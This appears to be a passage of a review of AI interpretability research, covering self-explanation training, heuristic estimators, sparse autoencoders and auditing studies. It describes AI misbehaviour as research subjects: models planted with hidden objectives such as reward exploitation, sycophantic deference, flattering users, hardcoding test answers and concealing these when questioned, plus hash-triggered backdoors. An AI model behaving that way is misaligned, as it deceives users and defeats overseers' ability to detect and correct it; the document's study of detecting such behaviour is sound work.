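Hase and Potts trained models to write chain-of-thought reasoning that helps a simulator predict their answers. In their main experiment, a model answers a question that contains a cue. A simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts what it would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, for instance to state that the cue influenced it, until the simulator predicts correctly or the model has tried ten times. Training then makes the model more likely to write the successful version and less likely to write the original.

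They scored the results by how well the simulator could detect the influence of a cue:

score = √(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

A model that always attributed answers to the cue would score poorly, because the second share would be close to zero. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. When the task was to decide how two sentences are logically related, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

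In one question from the experiment, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without saying that the user's opinion had affected its answer. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The model still deferred to the user, which the training doesn't discourage, but someone reading its reasoning could now see that it was doing so.

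The improvement carried over to cues and datasets absent from training, so the model had learned more than a list of cues to mention. It did not carry over well to cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For another model, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

The gains were also much smaller without planted cues. Hase and Potts separately trained models on related questions that a language model wrote, for example by replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, it improved even when it was given only the model's answers, because training had made those answers more predictable. Similarly, a bank could make the false income rule true by switching to a model that does base loans on income, but the rule would still be the wrong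 explanation of the old decisions.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to reproduce the reports of CHIVE's investigations instead of training on simulators' success. These reports list the causes of a behaviour and the edits that support them. The resulting explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. They contained confident, specific predictions about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. Weak simulators could still gain from them because their own predictions were seldom better, while strong ones abandoned correct predictions they had made from the conversation alone. The smaller trained model had learned to name a cause but not to tell whether it had made a difference. In a hint test, it cited the user's opinion as the cause of 84% of the answers that the opinion had changed and 82% of those it had not.

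Training worked better on the narrower task of answering whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. The trained models improved on new conversations and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. This skill may be knowledge of how such models usually behave, which an outside observer could learn just as well. It also requires someone else to suggest the edit, whereas a useful explanation should identify a cause the reader hadn't thought of.

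## Whether a person needs to understand the explanation (2022–2026)

Models write self-explanations in ordinary language, which has words only for distinctions that people already make. A network may rely on distinctions that people don't make. If so, an explanation that people can follow may be wrong about the causes, and people may be unable to follow a correct one. Some researchers think the field has to assume that this rarely happens. Others would rather teach people new concepts, study behaviour instead, or have a computer read the explanation.

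### The conjecture that people can understand what networks learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on an unproven conjecture. Trained networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data, they argue, only because they have learned regularities in that data. These regularities give a network an internal structure that is shorter to describe than a list of all its outputs. In their view this structure already explains the network's behaviour, and researchers only have to extract it. An extracted explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching outputs is not enough, so the explanation "it checks a list of postcodes" would be faithful to only one of the two banks, even though their decisions are identical.

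People then have to understand what the researchers extract. Some of a network's concepts may be unfamiliar but learnable with effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if the network relies on it but nobody can translate it into terms that people understand. They conjecture that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, or, in a weaker version, most of it. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Both versions assume that people can take as long as they need and use tools such as external memory.

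Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true, only that the field needs it. They think a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers reconsider their direction, because research can't explain a network to people if most of what drives it is alien. They leave the "class" of systems undefined. The idea behind the conjecture comes from the physicist David Deutsch and resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But simulation takes only time and memory, so someone can run the loan model from its weights without understanding it.

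The field may also need the conjecture less than they suggest. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the model itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces a chain of causes and makes testable claims. The conjecture is necessary for explaining networks to people, but this definition doesn't mention people, so an explanation that only a computer could use might still meet it.

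Finding an explanation that people understand does little to confirm the conjecture, because the explanation may be false. In a companion paper, *An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same model on the same task. Both teams' explanations seemed valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that even a label such as "borzoi detector" for part of an image classifier may reflect a subjective human choice. According to the review, researchers often assume that readable descriptions match causal mechanisms.

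### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A computer can check a proof even if no person can follow it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to measure how much an explanation captures. They trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They found that a network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

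They then wrote proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. The most direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy without using any knowledge of how the network works, but it was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. Other proofs use the explanation to save work. For example, the order of the numbers has little effect on the network, so a proof can put an upper limit on that effect instead of checking every order.

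| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the network's main pathways separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The loan model shows why understanding shortens a proof. With 1,000 postcodes, 100 income bands and 50 possible ages, there are five million different forms. Someone who has established that only the postcode matters can check 1,000 forms and know the decision on all five million. The false income rule can't shorten the proof this way, because two people with the same income may get different decisions.

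This measure separates understanding from prediction. Running the model on every input predicts everything it does without requiring any understanding, so an explanation is scored by how much of that work it saves. Gross and colleagues also found some evidence that, for proofs of a given length, more faithful explanations give better guarantees.

The guarantees in the table get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained, like an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible. Some parts of a network look like noise. The noise may be harmless in practice, but the worst cases add up across these parts until the guarantee is worthless.

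### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, concluded that guarantees of this kind will not be workable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes replacing proofs with heuristic arguments, which give a best guess based on the structure identified so far and treat everything else as unrelated. A heuristic argument about the same small networks came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

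A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that turns such arguments into numbers. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write its output as *G*(*Y* | π), the estimate of a quantity *Y* given the argument π. In their example, *Y* is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102, …, √120. Before any calculation, the estimator treats each of the 20 digits as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument proves that the digit from √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once the estimator has all 20 digits, it gives the correct sum, 78.

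A program that checks proofs can only accept or reject them, whereas an estimator always gives a number and revises it when new arguments arrive. If an argument proves that *Y* is between 70 and 80, the estimate must still fall in that range. Christiano and colleagues also want the estimator's errors to be unpredictable. If earlier arguments make it likely that the next one will raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher. Nobody has yet built a general estimator with all the properties they want, and they show that one natural way of making its errors unpredictable is computationally intractable even for a fairly simple problem.

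ARC scores a heuristic explanation by adding two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits. The first is how many things about the explanation could have been otherwise, and the second is how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of simple logic gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
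|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate outputs "true" if either of its inputs is true | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| As above, and the circuit's two halves always give opposite results | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation accounts for the behaviour completely, since one of two opposite results is always true. People can easily follow it, but that doesn't affect its score. ARC expects explanations of real networks may be as long as the networks themselves and as hard for people to understand. It wants to find them by automatic optimisation while a network trains. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* expresses the hope that this would also settle what an explanation can take for granted, for example that "Obama" follows "Barack".

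ARC still tests explanations by prediction, but with an algorithm in place of a person. The algorithm uses an explanation to predict a model's average output, or how often the model will do something. Leakage is a problem here too, because an explanation could simply state the average. ARC's *Competing with sampling* addresses this by requiring the algorithm to use one explanation to answer questions picked at random from a large set, much as Hase and Bansal tested people on new inputs.

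ARC also restricts how the algorithm may predict. If a model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, someone who relies on samples would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimator would count those 100 inputs but would not extrapolate to the rest without an explanation that justified it. Its predictions therefore have to come from how the model works, which rules out explanations like the income rule that only match the outputs on a sample.

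The same explanations might also reveal that a model has given an ordinary output for an unusual reason, which ARC calls a mechanistic anomaly. Suppose the loan model also had a hidden rule to approve any form that contains a certain phrase. Researchers could first use the postcode list to explain every approval among forms they trust. If a new form contained the phrase, the list would not fully explain its approval. A computer could then flag the form, even though approvals are common and nobody had known about the phrase. But the computer would have to distinguish hidden rules from harmless novelties, such as a newly built street.

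So far, ARC has good results only for untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. An algorithm estimated the networks' average output from their weights, without running them, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same accuracy. However, it often took longer because nobody had optimised it for the hardware. It also relies on the weights being random, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

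The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use explanations that people may not be able to read to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Even if this works, people will still have to decide what to ask. Another AI system would judge what counts as a catastrophe, and ARC admits that a smarter model could fool this judge. An explanation that nobody can read also can't alert people to problems they hadn't thought of, which was Doshi-Velez and Kim's main reason for wanting explanations.

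### Teaching people new concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also start from the idea that people and machines have different concepts, but they see this as a communication problem. They propose inventing words that people and models can share, some for human concepts that a model should learn and others for a model's concepts that people lack. A useful word has to be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

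As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of the model's responses, and another made them more varied.

These examples show that a new word can change what a model does, but people already understood length and variety. If the word named a concept that people lack, they would also have to learn what it means. A prediction test could check this by showing people some examples and asking them whether the word applies to new cases. If they could answer reliably, the concept would no longer be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. A separate test inside the model would still be needed to show that the model uses the concept when nobody mentions the word.

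Been Kim, who proposed the prediction test with Doshi-Velez in 2017, suggested a more active role for models in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), written with Hewitt and others. They proposed that a model explain itself over a conversation, work out what the user already understands and adapt its explanations accordingly, with success depending on whether the user learns.

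This could help with a weakness of earlier experiments, in which everyone got the same explanation whatever they had misunderstood. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, because the user's replies shape the explanation, so a good result may be due to the user's ability. By the proposal's own account, the approach is less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model may be deceptive. Information about what a user believes can help a model mislead the user as well as teach them. Herman's warning about persuasive explanations also applies, since a model trained to satisfy its users could learn to tell them what they expect.

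### Relying on behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model is the right starting point for some of the field's main questions, those about whether language models have anything like beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers usually match one of these categories to a pattern of activations or a circuit, but Friedman and Duede consider these methods too fragile to answer the question. They want researchers to test a model's behaviour severely in many realistic settings, and to use mechanistic tools as part of that work.

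Their position makes sense for this kind of claim. Researchers can't tell from activations alone that a pattern is an intention to deceive, because having an intention is partly a matter of how one acts in different situations. Researchers also found mistakes in descriptions of single neurons partly by testing the neurons on more text.

Another argument for relying on behaviour is that people have never understood each other mechanistically. Patients trust surgeons because of the surgeons' training, exams and past operations, without knowing how their brains work. On this view, demanding mechanistic understanding of AI systems would be a double standard.

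This is a good argument for using some systems that nobody fully understands, but a weaker argument against trying to understand them. An exam is good evidence about a surgeon partly because people resemble each other, so someone who can explain a procedure and has performed it under supervision probably won't make a bizarre mistake the next day. A model may pass the same exam and fail in ways that no person would. Patients also rely on track records because they have nothing better, whereas a model's developer can inspect and change every weight. No behavioural test on loan forms could distinguish the two banks' models.

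### Why not just run the model?

Prediction is a useful goal for interpretability when people can't run the model on the inputs that matter. Someone who has the model's weights and a particular input doesn't need an explanation to predict the output, because they can run the model, which is more accurate and requires no understanding.

An explanation can save many runs of a model when the important inputs are rare. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs, and multiply them. But this works only if the explanation is right. If the three conditions always occurred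 together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

There is some evidence that this works outside such examples. On networks with random weights, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, reports that methods using a model's internal values also estimate the probabilities of rare outputs better than simple sampling does.

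Some situations can't be staged. To learn how a model would behave during a war, researchers would have to simulate one convincingly, and a model that recognised the simulation might behave differently in a real war. Other inputs, such as the next census, don't exist yet, so the second bank can't run its loan model on them. But if the bank knows the model's threshold for ethnic make-up, it can predict what will happen when an area crosses that threshold.

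People may also want to know something about all possible inputs, such as whether a model ever reveals a password. Gross and colleagues could run every input only because there were just 16.8 million. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are 20 tokens long. Nobody can run them all, so a claim about all of them has to rest on an argument about how the model works.

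A more serious objection is that there may be no quicker way to predict some behaviour than to run the system. Hash functions, which scramble data until it looks random, are a likely example. ARC accepts this and doesn't expect any explanation to do better than treating a hash function's output as random. It therefore claims only that its estimators can always match sampling, though it expects them to do much better when a network has a lot of structure. Trained networks probably do, since they could not handle new inputs otherwise, but nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour that structure accounts for.

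The overall pattern of outputs may be predictable even when individual outputs are not. Finding the sixth digit of √101 takes some calculation, but one can estimate the sum of 20 such digits without calculating any of them. An explanation can also reduce the number of runs needed to learn what a program does. In another of ARC's examples, a program reads 100 bits, each 0 or 1, but only the first ten affect its output. It outputs 1 for 49% of the combinations of those ten bits, and there is no deeper reason for this number, so someone still has to run the program to find it. But anyone who knows that the other 90 bits don't matter can get the exact answer from 1,024 runs, instead of the roughly 10³⁰ needed to try every input.

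The same applies to a deliberately hidden fault. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input equals a number stored in its weights. Its developers could not tell from the weights which input triggers the fault, and they would almost certainly not find that input by testing millions of them. An explanation could still show them that the model makes this comparison, and they could then remove the comparison without finding the trigger.

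## Judging interpretability by what it lets people do (2025–2026)

From 2025, several groups of researchers proposed judging interpretability by whether it helps people achieve something they care about better than simpler methods do. This adds a third standard, practical results, to prediction and faithfulness. An explanation can meet this standard without helping people predict what a model will do. For example, developers can use an explanation to work out what to change to remove a hidden fault, even if they never find its trigger and so can't predict which inputs would have set it off.

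### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

The proposal grew partly out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Researchers hoped that each feature an autoencoder finds in a model's activations would match a concept the model uses. Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to check the features against, so researchers mostly scored autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt the activations from a few features.

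In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of a different kind of test. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar requests. A detector that relied on a few meaningful features should pick up the harmful intent itself, while one that used all the activations might also learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

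They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, a chatbot model with nine billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and the test used jailbreaks that were absent from the detectors' training data. Some harmless prompts contained a dangerous request but only asked the model to do something like repeat it in capital letters.

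The simplest detector was a linear probe on all the activations at one point in the model. It scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A detector that used the best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could fit them, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations rebuilt from the features than on the originals, so the autoencoders had lost some of the relevant information.

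The features did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their training data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, which probably helped the linear probes too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

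It is hard to tell why the autoencoders failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. Or the autoencoders may have learned the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. On artificial data with known true features, their autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

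Smith and colleagues did not consider their result decisive, but other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. It still expected autoencoders to be useful in some cases, especially for investigating failures that nobody understands.

The comparison also shows how the practical standard differs from the other two. If only detection matters, the linear probe is the better method here, even though it explains less. A company can use it to detect harmful requests without learning how the model will respond or why.

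### Proxy tasks in place of reverse-engineering

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, calls the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The team thought incomplete explanations had already proved useful and that a complete account of a large network was still far off.

Its method starts with a goal, such as ensuring that a future model behaves well even when it doesn't think it is being tested. Researchers often can't measure progress towards such a goal directly, so they choose a proxy task they can carry out on current models. They then try the simplest technique that might work, such as asking the model different questions or reading its written reasoning, and turn to more complicated ones only if it fails.

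In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave two reasons for choosing tasks this way. Researchers easily fool themselves, so they need an objective test of whether their findings are true. But a true finding may still be useless, so the test should also be a proxy for something that matters.

For the loan model, the goal might be to prevent unlawful discrimination. As a proxy task, researchers could build several loan models with known forms of discrimination and ask investigators to find them without being told what they are. The investigators should start by changing one entry at a time on the application form, which would quickly expose the postcode rule. They would need to look inside the model only if this failed, as it would for telling apart the two banks with identical decisions.

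The team still accepts prediction as a proxy task, in which researchers use an explanation to predict what an intervention will do and check that the prediction comes true, provided that understanding the behaviour serves the larger goal. Researchers taking this pragmatic approach judge an explanation by whether anyone needed it, in addition to the two earlier standards of whether it predicts well and whether it is correct.

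### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing experiments are a good example of a proxy task. Researchers train a model to have a flaw, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it. These experiments are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

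In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

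In every version of the experiment, the agent could chat with the model and write its system prompt. In most versions, it also had one of 12 other tools. Seven of these used only the model's text, and five used its activations. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent listed ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

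Three of the text tools got the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. One let the agent write the first words of the model's answer, one had the model write the user's next message, and one had it continue a piece of text outside any conversation. Each also had an assisted version, in which another language model generated many varied prompts for the agent.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
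|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Activations changed to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The five tools that used activations helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points.

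One success involved models that were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts on one such model when it could only chat with it. When it also saw sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of governments, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight attempts. But it succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain English, and in 15 with each of two of the assisted text tools.

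A tool could also reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The autoencoder displayed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When the researchers changed a model's activations to make it more honest, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

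A prediction test would not have measured this, because the experimenter chooses the inputs and the observer only has to predict the outputs. An investigator has to decide what to ask, notice that something is odd and form a hypothesis about it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was harder than checking one. An observer who didn't know about the model's preference for Russia could still predict most of its answers, and would score well on a test with few questions about foreign policy.

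However, the audit measures less than a faithfulness test would. The agent succeeds by describing the behaviour, even if it can't explain how the model produces it. It can also succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones, whereas a company with ten suspicions about a model would still have to find out which was true. Because the investigator was an AI agent, the results don't show which tools would help a human team.

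### Explanations that lead to decisions

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of the practical standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings change the decisions people make in pursuit of goals other than interpretability. How actionable it is depends on concreteness, which is how precise its recommendations are, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that following them works.

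A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Orgad and colleagues place early work on circuits in this group, including the circuit that lets GPT-2 complete sentences about John and Mary, though they consider such exploratory research essential. A proposal can also be concrete but untested. In the loan example, the income rule implies that refused applicants should earn more, which is precise advice but would fail validation.

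Orgad and colleagues object to researchers comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They want researchers to compare any method meant to change a model's behavior with ordinary ways of changing it, such as writing better instructions or fine-tuning (training the model further on suitable examples). They cite a benchmark in which these two often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The comparison shows whether understanding the model is worth the extra effort.

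They keep the older standards. They still want researchers to intervene on the parts of a model that an explanation identifies, and to check that the target behaviour changes while other behaviours stay the same. When explanations are used to decide whether to trust a model, they ask for evidence that the decisions improve, which earlier experiments often failed to find. They treat understandability and faithfulness as independent.

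Which explanation is useful also depends on the reader. Orgad and colleagues list five audiences, including domain experts, AI developers, and policymakers and auditors. In a hypothetical example, a model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Many of its training images came from a ward for patients with severe pneumonia, where the scanner prints a small mark in one corner. The model has learned to treat this mark as a sign of the disease.

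| Reader | Decision | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to trust the result for this patient | "This result depends mostly on a mark in the corner and hardly at all on the lungs." |
| Developer | How to correct the model | "These 400 training images carry the mark, and nearly all of them show pneumonia." |
| Auditor | Whether the hospital may keep using the model | "The mark changes the result for 6% of patients, most of them from one ward." |

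All three explanations are faithful, but each would be much less useful to the other two people. The clinician can't tell from the 6% figure whether this patient is affected, and a list of training images won't help during an appointment. The developer can't correct the model from the explanation of one X-ray. The auditor needs to know how often the problem occurs, which neither of the other explanations gives. A single score for the quality of an explanation would have to ignore these differences.

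Orgad and colleagues also think that practical use makes interpretability findings more trustworthy, because a finding that leads to a working application is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. This is true up to a point, but an application can work without showing that the explanation behind it is correct. One of their examples of well-validated research is a group of methods for editing facts in language models, yet causal tracing proved a poor guide to where to make such edits. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented punctuation system would also pass a practical test.

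### Teaching chess grandmasters

An explanation can also be useful if it helps people learn something new from the model. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction in its activations, *v*, that distinguished them at every step. If *z*⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for those in a worse one, they solved:

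minimise the sum of the absolute values in *v*, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in *v* to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The researchers then looked for positions in which the same direction separated good continuations from bad ones, and used these positions as examples of the concept.

To find which concepts were worth teaching, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in the example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because games between people could account for them as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

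Four top grandmasters took part in the study, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same positions, with no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
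|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four positions at first and two of four afterwards.

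Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. With only four players, differences in the difficulty of the positions could have affected the results. The players may also have learned from AlphaZero's solutions to look for strange moves in general, rather than learning particular concepts. Testing them on positions based on concepts they had not studied would have helped to show which they had learned.

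An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so this was also a test of forward simulation. Here the prediction standard and the practical one give the same result, because AlphaZero plays better than the grandmasters, and anyone who learns to predict its moves will probably play better too. This wasn't true in most of the earlier experiments, where, for example, someone who learned to predict the loan model would only have learned to make its mistakes.

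The result also bears on whether people can learn concepts they have no words for. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from examples alone, and the researchers struggled to describe what the examples had in common. But nobody showed that the players had learned the same concept as AlphaZero. This might matter to a safety researcher, if not to a chess player, because a slightly different concept could lead to different predictions in unfamiliar situations.

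### Curiosity and the field's record

Soon after the Google DeepMind team announced its change of direction, the organisers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop asked David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, for his opinion. He replied with a story about Venetian glassmaking, as he recounts in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful results.

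History offers some support for this. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that number theory seemed to have no practical use until modern encryption, and that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. These examples show that a field can turn out to be useful even if it has no early applications. But we can't use them to estimate how often curiosity-driven research becomes useful, because they leave out the fields that never did.

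The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Orgad and colleagues don't want every paper to have an immediate use, and the Google DeepMind team accepts exploratory work as long as researchers regularly check whether it has led to something they can test. They still disagree about how much a failed test should count against a method. Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in autoencoders from one that researchers could fix. Researchers would therefore keep working on autoencoders only if they expected a fix.

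In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott made a more sweeping criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary in AI Frontiers. They compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a model, whose weights may take up terabytes, into a paragraph that a person can understand. An explanation that short, they argue, would have to leave out rare cases, where many dangers lie. They also list methods, from heat maps to sparse autoencoders, that caused excitement and later disappointed.

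The compression argument is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. The postcode rule is a single sentence, however many weights the loan model uses to apply it. Rare cases are a more serious problem, since even a good general account of the loan model could miss a rule about one unusual phrase. An explanation of that rule could still be short, but someone would first have to find the rule.

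Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working with patterns of activation across many neurons and using them to make models more honest or harder to attack. This is also a practical standard, because it judges a method by how well it controls a model. Such methods had mixed results in the auditing experiment. Changing activations to encourage honesty made the agent less successful than it was with no tool, but changing them in a direction associated with confessing was one of the better activation-based techniques.

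Potts answers the argument from complexity by saying that people built these networks and can inspect every part, whereas biologists aren't discouraged from studying systems that nobody designed. Researchers can therefore run better experiments on networks than on cells, but the results may not be simple, because nobody designed the contents of a network's weights. He also rejects the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a better one, and the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns, as in "ABABA", later helped researchers design other kinds of language model.

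Potts takes most seriously the criticism that interpretability has done little for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or any particular weights as the cause. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on extensive testing of its behaviour and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. At least one example since then is closer to what he was looking for. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of activations during a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the concrete and well-validated uses of interpretability.

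### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

A proxy task is useful only while success at it means progress towards the goal, and people may not notice when this stops being true. For example, newer sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately, which looked like progress, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this accuracy may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Researchers could see the problem only after trying such tasks.

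Auditing experiments could go wrong in the same way, because they use flaws that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a flaw through training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, so planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Their results also depended heavily on how they had planted the flaw. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool, which has the model continue a piece of text, succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group, which had been trained largely on such texts. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, so testing only the easiest group would have made the tools look much more effective than they were on harder models.

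*How to train your model organism* (2026) examines this dependence. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. Here the flaw was a gender or racial bias in a medical setting. A tool that translates activations into words revealed less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more about the racial bias in models that were more accurate at their medical task (0.49). A tool's score therefore depends partly on how well the researchers made the test model, and the direction of the effect can differ between biases.

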